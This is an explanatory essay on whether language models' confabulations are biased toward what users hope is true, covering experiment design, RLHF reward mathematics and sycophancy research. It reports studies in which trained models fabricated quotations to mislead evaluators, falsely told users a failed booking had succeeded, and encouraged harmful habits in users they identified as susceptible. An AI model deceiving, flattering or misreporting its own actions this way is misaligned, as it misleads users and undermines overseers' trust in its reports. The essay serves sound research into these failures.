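# Are AI Models' Confabulations Biased Toward What the User Wants to Be True?

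## What the question means and how it can be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state things that have no basis, such as citing a court case or software package that doesn't exist, or reporting a test run that never took place. Some of these inventions are what the person asking would have liked to be true. An example comes from Soundslice, a website for practising music, whose scanner turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. Over several months, screenshots of ChatGPT sessions began appearing in the scanner's error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in text characters. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, writes that the company was puzzled for weeks, until it tried ChatGPT and found that the chatbot was telling people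 to open a Soundslice account and import their tablature to hear it. Soundslice had never supported the format, but new users kept arriving expecting it to, so the company built the importer.

The invented feature was one that users wanted, since they had tablature and hoped to listen to it. Other inventions are unwelcome to the users who receive them. In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, were logged out when they switched devices, and a support bot told them this was expected under a new login policy. No such policy existed, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), and the company said it was looking into a bug. Reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. The same article mentions an Air Canada chatbot that told customers about a refund policy the airline did not have, which is again an invention users would welcome. Because examples can be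 found for either side, settling whether inventions lean toward what users hope requires a definition that an experiment could test.

### The terms

A confabulation is a specific, confident statement that a model produces without knowledge or evidence behind it. Much of the literature says "hallucination" instead, often in a wider sense. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for any confident output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source material the model received. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist through any change short of retraining the model, and tentatively attributes them to missing or inaccessible memory. It uses "semantic illusions" for errors on facts that the same model gets right on another attempt or in another wording. The distinction matters here because the user's wishes could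 lead a model either to contradict a fact it is able to recall or to invent an answer it doesn't have. A clean test of bias in what models invent therefore uses questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

An invented statement is welcome if the user hopes it is true and unwelcome if they hope it is false. The same statement can therefore be welcome to one user and unwelcome to another. For example, "This building bans dogs" is bad news for a dog owner but good news for a tenant who is allergic to dogs.

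Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user when the facts call for correction or doubt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) stresses the last part of that definition, because a model that agrees with a correct claim is simply right. Its grading procedure therefore first determines whether a user's claim is valid, refuted, contested or impossible to check, and then classifies the model's response. Sycophancy and confabulation overlap, but each can occur without the other. A model can flatter a poet by praising a weak poem without inventing any fact, and Cursor's bot invented a fact without flattering anyone. Tests of sycophancy also typically give the model an opinion to agree or disagree with, whereas a guitarist who asks how to play back some tablature has expressed no opinion about Soundslice, and the model has to infer the guitarist's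 hope from the request.

The later stages of training are most often suspected of causing this bias. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then gather preference data, which record which of two or more answers a human or AI judge preferred. The judge is not always the user who wants a particular answer to be true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users on an open platform, Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who had to imagine that they had written the request themselves, and Community Alignment contains four-way comparisons by annotators in five countries. Developers use such data to train a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model,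 or a rater, scores highly.

No step in that sequence requires anyone to check whether an answer is true. A judge who had never used Soundslice might well prefer the answer with the import feature to an answer of "I don't know". Developers can avoid this with a verifiable reward, a training score they compute by checking the answer against a fact, a registry or a test, but many questions can't be checked this way.

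### Three quantities, of which one is directional bias

People who complain that a chatbot tells them what they want to hear may have any of three measures in mind. The first is how often the model gives a definite answer to questions it has no means of answering, instead of abstaining by saying "I don't know" or reporting that something could not be done or found. The second is the share of these invented answers that the user would welcome. The third is how far the invented answers shift when only the user's wish changes, and it is the only one of the three that measures directional bias.

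In an invented example, two groups of prospective tenants ask a chatbot whether an apartment building allows dogs. The chatbot has no access to the lease and no record of the building, so it cannot know. Everyone in the first group owns a dog and hopes the answer is yes, while everyone in the second has an allergy and hopes it is no. Both groups ask the question in the same words, and their prompts differ only in a sentence about what the tenant hopes.

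| | "Yes" | "No" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants hoping for yes | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Tenants hoping for no | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The chatbot invents an answer 70% of the time in both groups, so the wish has no effect on how often it invents. It does affect what the chatbot invents:

directional bias = P("yes" | hopes for yes) − P("yes" | hopes for no) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Changing the user's wish shifts the rate of "yes" answers by 20 percentage points and the rate of "no" answers by the same amount in the opposite direction. Of the invented answers that dog owners receive, 50 in 70 (71%) are what they hoped for, compared with 40 in 70 (57%) for tenants with an allergy.

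If the tenants with an allergy had received the same answers as the dog owners (50% yes, 20% no, 30% don't know), the directional bias would be zero, because the chatbot would be answering everyone alike. Dog owners would still welcome 71% of the answers it invented for them. If nine in ten of the people who ask about dogs own one, which is plausible, then of every 100 people asking, 45 dog owners and 2 tenants with an allergy would get an invented answer they welcome. That is 47 of 70 invented answers, or 67%. With the same mix of tenants, the biased chatbot in the table would reach 49 of 70, or 70%. Counting welcome inventions would therefore hardly distinguish the two chatbots, even though one has a directional bias of 20 points and the other has none.

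The share of "don't know" answers also matters. If tenants hoping for no had received 30% yes, 20% no and 50% don't know, the wish would again have moved "yes" by 20 points, but the chatbot would have replaced unwelcome answers with "don't know" instead of inventing welcome ones. An experimenter who discarded the abstentions before counting would miss this difference. It also helps to add a third group of tenants who express no hope. If they received 40% yes, 40% no and 20% don't know, the experimenter would learn that stating any hope makes the chatbot more cautious. If their results matched the lower row of the table, the experimenter would learn that only hoping for yes changes the answers.

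For the subtraction to be meaningful, the sentence that conveys the wish should carry no evidence about the answer. If a tenant adds that the letting agent has already met the dog, the chatbot has a reason to guess yes, and a guess based on that reason is inference, not bias. The question should also stay the same for both groups. If the experimenter asks dog owners whether the building allows dogs and asks the other group whether it bans them, a model that says yes to nearly everything will appear to please both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take a related precaution in their tests of sycophancy by writing each user message in advance, so that they can compare models and conditions on identical input.

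Sample size limits how small a bias an experiment can detect. With 100 independent answers in each group, the standard error of the 20-point difference is the square root of (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7)/100, or about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 33 points. With 1,000 answers in each group, the interval narrows to about 16 to 24 points. A bias of two or three points could be real and could matter across millions of conversations, yet be too small to detect in an experiment of ordinary size.

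Liang and colleagues propose a measure that sounds similar and captures something else. Their Bullshit Index compares the probability *p* that a model internally assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it (*y* = 1) or denies it (*y* = 0), over many statements:

BI = 1 − |r(*p*, *y*)|

where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that the model's claims depend closely on what it internally treats as true. An index near 1 means that they hardly depend on it. The user's wish appears nowhere in the formula. A chatbot that answered every question about dogs by the toss of a coin would score close to 1 and have no directional bias whatever. The shopping experiment in the same paper varies the facts and the training while the shopper always wants the feature, so it speaks to how often inventions are welcome and not to what happens when the wish changes.

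### How inventions can look wishful without being so

Most known examples of confabulations that tell users what they want to hear come from anecdotes and logs, where nobody has varied what the user wanted. At least four things could make such confabulations common in these records even if users' hopes had no effect on what models say.

People mostly ask about things they hope exist. A programmer asks for a package that does a certain job, and a lawyer asks for a case that supports the client. An invented answer that fits the request will therefore tend to be welcome. Some requests leave little room for any other kind of invention because they contain a false premise, something untrue that the question takes for granted. If a student asks which study proved that chess lessons raise school grades, when no study has, the model will either correct the premise or invent the study the student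 wanted.

Some guesses are also more likely than others, whoever is asking. A model with no record of a fact can guess what is usual. Plenty of music software imports several file formats, so a model trained on little about Soundslice except that it is a music site might reasonably guess that it imports one more. When a model's code or advice names a package that doesn't exist, which programmers call a package hallucination, the invented name may follow the naming habits of real packages. Pleasant outcomes can also be common. Tutorials mostly show code that runs, so a model that learned from them might report that the code ran simply because such passages usually continue that way.

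Test scoring is another possible source. Many tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune a model to such tests encourage it to guess. A user who wanted an answer may take the guess for eagerness to please, although the same rule would produce just as many unwelcome guesses. Cursor's login policy could be an example, since it answered the customer's question about the logouts and the customer hated it, but one incident cannot establish the cause.

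The inventions that users fail to catch may be more welcome than the ones models produce overall. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that users may more readily accept invented content that fits what they already believe or want to be true, and may check it less. It adds that warning people about possible errors often fails to prevent this. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces 100 inventions, half of them welcome. If users catch 80% of the unwelcome ones and 40% of the welcome ones, 10 unwelcome and 30 welcome inventions survive, so three quarters of those that end up in essays, court filings and code are welcome. A similar selection affected the Soundslice case, which came to notice because people believed the claim and acted on it. If ChatGPT had wrongly told someone that no website could play their tablature, the error logs would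 have shown no trace of it. Publicity can also favor unwelcome inventions, as it did when the Cursor story spread because it made customers angry, but the two effects need not cancel out.

The comparison between two groups guards against all four, because each would leave the rows of the table identical, provided that the experimenter assigns the wishes and counts every reply. The comparison cannot explain why a difference appears. In the documents from which a model learned, statements of hope may precede good news more often than bad. A model could shift its answers for that reason alone, without any training that rewarded it for pleasing people. Telling these causes apart takes further experiments, in particular comparisons of the same model before and after RLHF.

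### Confabulation in patients

The word "confabulation" comes from clinical work on memory disorders. According to Schnider (2003), Korsakoff observed that many alcoholic patients with amnesia gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened, and these "pseudo-reminiscences" soon came to be called confabulations. The patients are sincere. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who says he has been married for four months when it has been thirty years, and then explains that his four children must be adopted. Several studies suggest that such stories are more pleasant than the truth. *The Pleasantness of False Beliefs* (2004) reviewed clinical notes on patients with frontal lesions and found that 79% of their confabulations were pleasant ones that arose in a low mood. In *Is the content of confabulation positive?*, Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008) had raters who did not know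 the hypothesis judge the false memories of 10 confabulating patients, 10 healthy people and four other amnesic patients. The confabulating patients distorted their past in more pleasant and self-enhancing ways than the others, and the more depressed they were, the more positive the content. Metcalf, Langdon and Coltheart (2010), in *The role of personal biases in the explanation of confabulation*, compared six patients' stories with their real situations and found a positive bias in the group, but not in every patient, and only for stories about the present. *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best* (2010) reports that, in 24 patients, false memories were more emotional than true ones, both pleasantly and unpleasantly. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) see no obvious positive bias in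 patients who act on their confabulations. These patients typically believe they have a business meeting or a family duty to attend to, which looks more like habit than wishful thinking. The samples are small and the disagreement is unresolved. These studies also concern the speaker's own wishes, whereas the question about language models concerns the listener's, so even a firm clinical result would not carry over.

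## The view that training on human preferences makes inventions pleasing

One explanation for why models might invent answers that users welcome is that the raters who compare answers during training favor them. A rater comparing two replies about a building's dog policy has no copy of the lease and cannot tell which reply is true. The rater therefore uses other standards, such as how helpful each reply seems and how the person who asked would take it. A confident "yes, dogs are allowed" does well by those standards, an equally confident "no" does somewhat worse, and "I don't know" seems unhelpful. A model trained on thousands of such comparisons will invent welcome answers more often.

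Training can make inventions pleasing without anyone wanting falsehoods. Honest raters may penalize every invention they catch, but they can catch only what they are able to check, and their liking for good news decides how they score the rest. The language model doesn't need to aim to please anyone either, since training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

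Developers commonly turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.8 gives 69%. In training, developers use the formula in reverse: they have the votes and look for the rewards that make those votes most likely. If raters choose a welcome invention over "don't know" 69% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 0.8, whatever the raters' reasons were.

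RLHF balances this reward against a penalty for straying from the language model's starting behavior. For each question, the best solution to that trade-off is

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty and hard optimization. Under this formula, a gap in reward multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(gap/β). With β at 0.2, a gap of 0.8 multiplies them by about 55. A preference that 31% of votes went against can thus become something the model does nearly every time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction is the same.

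An illustrative example shows what checking does to the result. Suppose that a welcome invention earns 1 if the rater doesn't catch it, an uncaught unwelcome invention earns 0.4, and "don't know" earns 0.2. Any invention that the rater catches earns −1. If raters check a share *v* of claims, and a check always exposes an invention, the average rewards are

welcome invention: (1 − *v*) × 1 + *v* × (−1) = 1 − 2*v*

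unwelcome invention: (1 − *v*) × 0.4 + *v* × (−1) = 0.4 − 1.4*v*

An unwelcome invention scores lower than "don't know" once raters check more than about 14% of claims, while a welcome one scores higher until they check 40%. Between those two rates, training favors welcome inventions over "don't know" but discourages unwelcome ones. The next table applies the formula for the optimum to a model that starts with no lean, with β at 0.2.

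| | Welcome invention | Unwelcome invention | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Raters check nothing | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Raters check 25% of claims | 71% | 8% | 21% |
| Raters check 60% of claims | 9% | 3% | 88% |

Training could create a directional bias this way where none existed. Suppose the chatbot in the tenants' example began by saying "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, whatever the tenant hoped. After training with a checking rate of 25%, tenants hoping for yes would hear "yes" 71% of the time, and tenants hoping for no would hear "yes" 8% of the time, a bias of more than 60 points. A checking rate of 60% would cut the bias to about 6 points because the chatbot would rarely invent an answer, but about three quarters of the remaining inventions would still match what the tenant hoped for.

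The result holds only if the reward model can infer the tenant's hope from the prompt. If the prompts don't reveal it, training can only reward the answer that suits most people who ask. The chatbot would then lean toward "yes" for everyone, and more of its inventions would be welcome, but the directional bias would be zero. The example also assumes that raters check good and bad news equally often. If they checked 20% of welcome claims and 40% of unwelcome ones, the average rewards would be 0.6 and −0.16, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.42 if they checked 30% of both. Averaging the rewards is also a simplification, because a reward model fitted to a mixture of careful and hurried votes would give somewhat different numbers.

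Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of the argument, applied to answers that agree with a user's false belief. If *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training, training changes it by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times a gap between the exponentiated rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it agrees only 1% of the time, so a biased reward has little effect on a model that reliably gives the right answer. Confabulation happens when the model lacks the answer, so if the same mathematics applies, raters' preference for good news should have its largest effect there.

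The proof also shows that raters can favor agreement in most votes without causing harm. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, the effect depends on the average log-odds across comparisons, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If raters favor the agreeable answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons and reject it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and mild optimization will reduce agreement. Heavy penalties for the inventions that raters occasionally catch could restrain the model in the same way as the −1 in the example above.

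Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, generated 64 answers per prompt that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement more common as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it made agreement rarer. Preference training can therefore favor either the user's mistake or the truth, and in this test it favored the truth more often. Since it doesn't always reward pleasing answers, the view has to be narrowed to the claim that raters' preferences favor such answers where raters cannot check them.

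### What raters and users prefer

The best-known evidence on what raters prefer comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), which studied models and data from 2023 and earlier. It used 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those comparisons alone. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

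Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can amplify a small shift. An answer that wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons has a reward advantage of 0.24, and at the β of 0.2 used above, optimization would more than triple its odds. The regression's weakness is its reliance on GPT-4 to judge truthfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later grading of the same dataset separates deserved agreement from sycophancy more directly.

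A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to testing invention. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. In one example, the user thinks that the sun looks yellow from space. The sycophantic reply agrees and supports the belief with an invention, claiming that photographs show a white sun because NASA's cameras have special filters that adjust its color. The reward model used in training Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, preferred such replies to a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

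Human judges did better than that suggests. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic reply with an explained correction and tended to choose the correction. They did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, as expected under this view if raters reward the truth only when they can recognize it. However, the sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had instructed a model to write them and kept the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. The result shows what raters might accept when sycophantic replies are very convincing, but not how often raters face that choice in ordinary training.

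The crowdworkers in that experiment did not hold the misconception themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a judge who shares the mistake will prefer answers that repeat it. Someone with a stake in the answer may be even easier to please. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 2,405 people in roughly that position across three experiments. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them wrong, then read a reply that sided with either them or the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified.

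Participants rated the replies that took their side as better and trusted them more. In a preprint covering two of the experiments (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the differences were 9% for quality, 6% to 9% for trust, and 13% for willingness to use the model again. According to Stanford University (2026), participants described both kinds of AI as objective equally often. One likely reason is that the flattering replies used neutral, academic-sounding language and rarely stated outright that the user was right.

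These results support two parts of the view, that people reward welcome answers and that they have trouble noticing when an answer panders to them. They don't test invention, because whether someone should apologize to a sister-in-law is not a fact that a model could fabricate. The experiments also compared a model told to approve with a model told to disapprove, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of scolding. Nobody rated a reply that said it couldn't judge, so the experiments compare the worked example's rewards for welcome and unwelcome answers but leave out its reward for "don't know".

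### Training models to convince evaluators

Two experiments went further and trained models on flawed approval to see what they would begin to assert. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training methods and paid people to find the errors. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with RLHF, one using a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments and the other using a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. In a programming task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write code and rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple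 tests of their own.

Thirty-five evaluators judged the reading answers and ten students with programming experience judged the code, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong outputs the evaluators accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

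| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time checking answers after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. One of those programs passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before RLHF failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.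 This suggests that the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The reading model persuaded people partly by inventing evidence. It fabricated support for wrong answers both before and after RLHF, but the earlier fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the later ones more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The researchers based this comparison on examples and evaluators' comments, and did not measure whether fabrications became more frequent.

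The study's results suggest that the worked example overestimates raters by assuming they catch inventions at a fixed rate. On the first reading task, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and 35% afterward. If a rejected answer counts as a caught invention, the rate would fall below the example's 40% threshold, where a welcome invention starts to earn more reward than "don't know". That threshold comes from made-up rewards, so crossing it means little, but training that weakens the checking it depends on could reinforce itself.

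The experiment shows that RLHF can make a model's inventions more convincing, but it leaves open whether RLHF also biases them toward what the user wants to be true. The evaluators had no stake in which answer was correct, and the model had no information about what any of them hoped. The experiment was also limited to small models, two kinds of task, and evaluators of broadly similar skill working under a time limit.

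### Training on users' thumbs

The experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) do involve a user's wishes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A second language model played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected rated conversations from the latest version of the model, then trained it to produce more of what the simulated users had liked and less of what they had disliked.

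In one set of conversations, a user asked for a ticket, and the assistant called a booking tool that returned an error. The user could not see the tool or the error, and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant stopped admitting the failure and began to report that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead asked the user for more details, as if it had not yet tried to book, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Similar harmful behavior emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

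The false confirmation is a welcome claim about the model's own action, and it emerged because the person giving the feedback couldn't check it. This is a small example of the mechanism the view proposes. But the model wasn't filling a gap in its knowledge, because it had received the error message, which contradicted what it told the user. The users' wishes also never varied, as in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, so the result cannot show a bias toward what users want.

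In another part of the study, training did make replies depend on the user. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from background information in the prompt and encourage their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. In conversations about politics, it learned to infer a user's opinion from the question and agree strongly. Models trained this way often showed no change on standard tests of sycophancy. If training on feedback can tailor advice and opinions this much, it could plausibly tailor invented facts too, though none of these conversations tested that.

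The setup made such effects easier to find. The researchers wrote the instructions that led the simulated users to give bad feedback, and they acknowledge that real users would often behave differently. They also note that people would probably soon discover that a booking confirmation was false. But a thumbs-up given before the discovery still counts in training, and users may never discover many inventions, such as a made-up detail in a school essay.

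### The GPT-4o rollback

Something similar happened with a commercial model in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the updated model was fawning on users, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

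OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not report a test that removed only the reward based on user ratings.

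The review before release also relied partly on user approval. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response. The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead both training and release decisions, even at a company with strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment.

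It is weak evidence about invented facts. OpenAI describes the update as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them toward impulsive actions. The company gives no figures on whether the update fabricated more than its predecessor, or whether its fabrications were more pleasing to users. It did evaluate hallucination at the time, but mainly to track overall progress and not to block a release, a policy it promised to change.

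## The view that inventions follow frequency and the wording of the request

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Few users would want any of these dates in particular to be true, so a preference for pleasing answers does little to explain the replies.

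A rival to the preference-training view, based on cases like this one, holds that a model that lacks a fact produces whatever its training makes most likely to follow the wording of the prompt. In this view, when the result suits the user, it is because people ask about things they hope for and often phrase the question as though the thing existed. This explanation doesn't depend on raters preferring good news, and it accounts equally well for Soundslice's nonexistent import feature and Cursor's nonexistent login policy.

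### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate text would invent things even if every document it learned from were true. Their proof links writing statements to sorting them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random but plausible errors. A language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly must also write errors:

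error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to answers above the threshold and how often those answers occur in real text.

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information might spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error and misclassifies the half of the test examples that are correct. With no answer above the threshold, δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ, because real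 text usually gives the date. The first stage of training pushes δ toward zero, which discourages the model from always answering "I don't know".

Errors should therefore be most common for facts that the training text rarely mentions. Einstein's birthday is mentioned often, and models seldom get it wrong. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the error rate after the first stage should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people mentioned only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions would be of people who don't appear in the training text.

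Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this, because under right-or-wrong scoring even an unlikely guess scores more on average than no answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Subtracting points for wrong answers would lower the average score from guessing. However, a model can guess without misleading anyone. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers to a set of research-level mathematics questions as guesses. It could still score points for a lucky answer, without the false confidence that makes a guess a confabulation.

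This theory does not include the user's hopes. Its formula counts all errors alike, so the formula could hold equally well whether a model's inventions all pleased the user or pleased nobody. An earlier version of the framework did not include a user because, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, it covered only text that a model generates without a prompt. The 2025 version added prompts.

Right-or-wrong scoring encourages a model to guess, and to give everyone the same guess rather than the answer each user hopes for. Suppose that 60% of apartment buildings allow dogs and that half the tenants who ask hope for a yes. A chatbot that tells everyone "yes" scores 0.60 on average. One that tells all tenants what they hope for scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50.

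### A familiar name as the trigger

Models often decline to answer, so anyone who holds this view must also explain why they sometimes guess and sometimes abstain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and turned groups of them up or down to see how the answers changed.

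When completing a sentence outside the chat format, the model gave "pickleball" as the sport played by someone named Michael Batkin. In a chat, it replied to the same question with an apology that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, which is why the model could answer "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

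The same switch can fail without any tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

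On this account, the model answers when it recognizes the name, and then says whatever is plausible. A student who badly wanted a paper by Batson would get an apology, and one with no interest in Karpathy would still get the ImageNet paper. But Lindsey and colleagues never varied what the user hoped for, so they could not have detected an effect of it. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and some interventions failed. Activating the "unknown name" features, for example, did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. One misattributed paper also cannot establish that models generally favor famous names when they invent citations, which would take a count of how prominent the authors in many invented citations are.

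### Questions that carry their own answers

Frequency alone doesn't explain why a model would invent the particular study that a student asked for. On this view, the rest of the explanation comes from how conversation works. The question "How old is the king of France?" assumes that France has a king. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and they call it accommodation when a listener adopts the assumption without comment so that the conversation can continue. Accommodation is usually sensible. For example, if a colleague mentions picking up her sister from the airport, her listeners can reasonably assume that she has a sister.

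Accepting a question's premise is usually sensible for models too. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested methods for making models reject false premises on four benchmarks. Methods that improved results on questions with false premises consistently worsened them on questions with true ones, largely because the checking step rejected premises it could not verify. With a realistic mix of questions, overall accuracy fell. For example, if 95 of 100 questions have true premises, a check that corrects two answers among the other five but causes four wrong answers among the 95 leaves the model with two fewer correct answers overall.

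Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, measured how readily models accept false premises about the recorded policy positions of four German parties. For each position, they asked directly whether the party supported the policy, and also asked a loaded question that presupposed the wrong answer. One loaded question, for instance, asked whether voters resented a party's opposition to border controls, which the party in fact supported. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41% of its replies to loaded questions, rejected it in 38%, and was imprecise in the rest. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, accepted it in 64% and rejected it in 10%.

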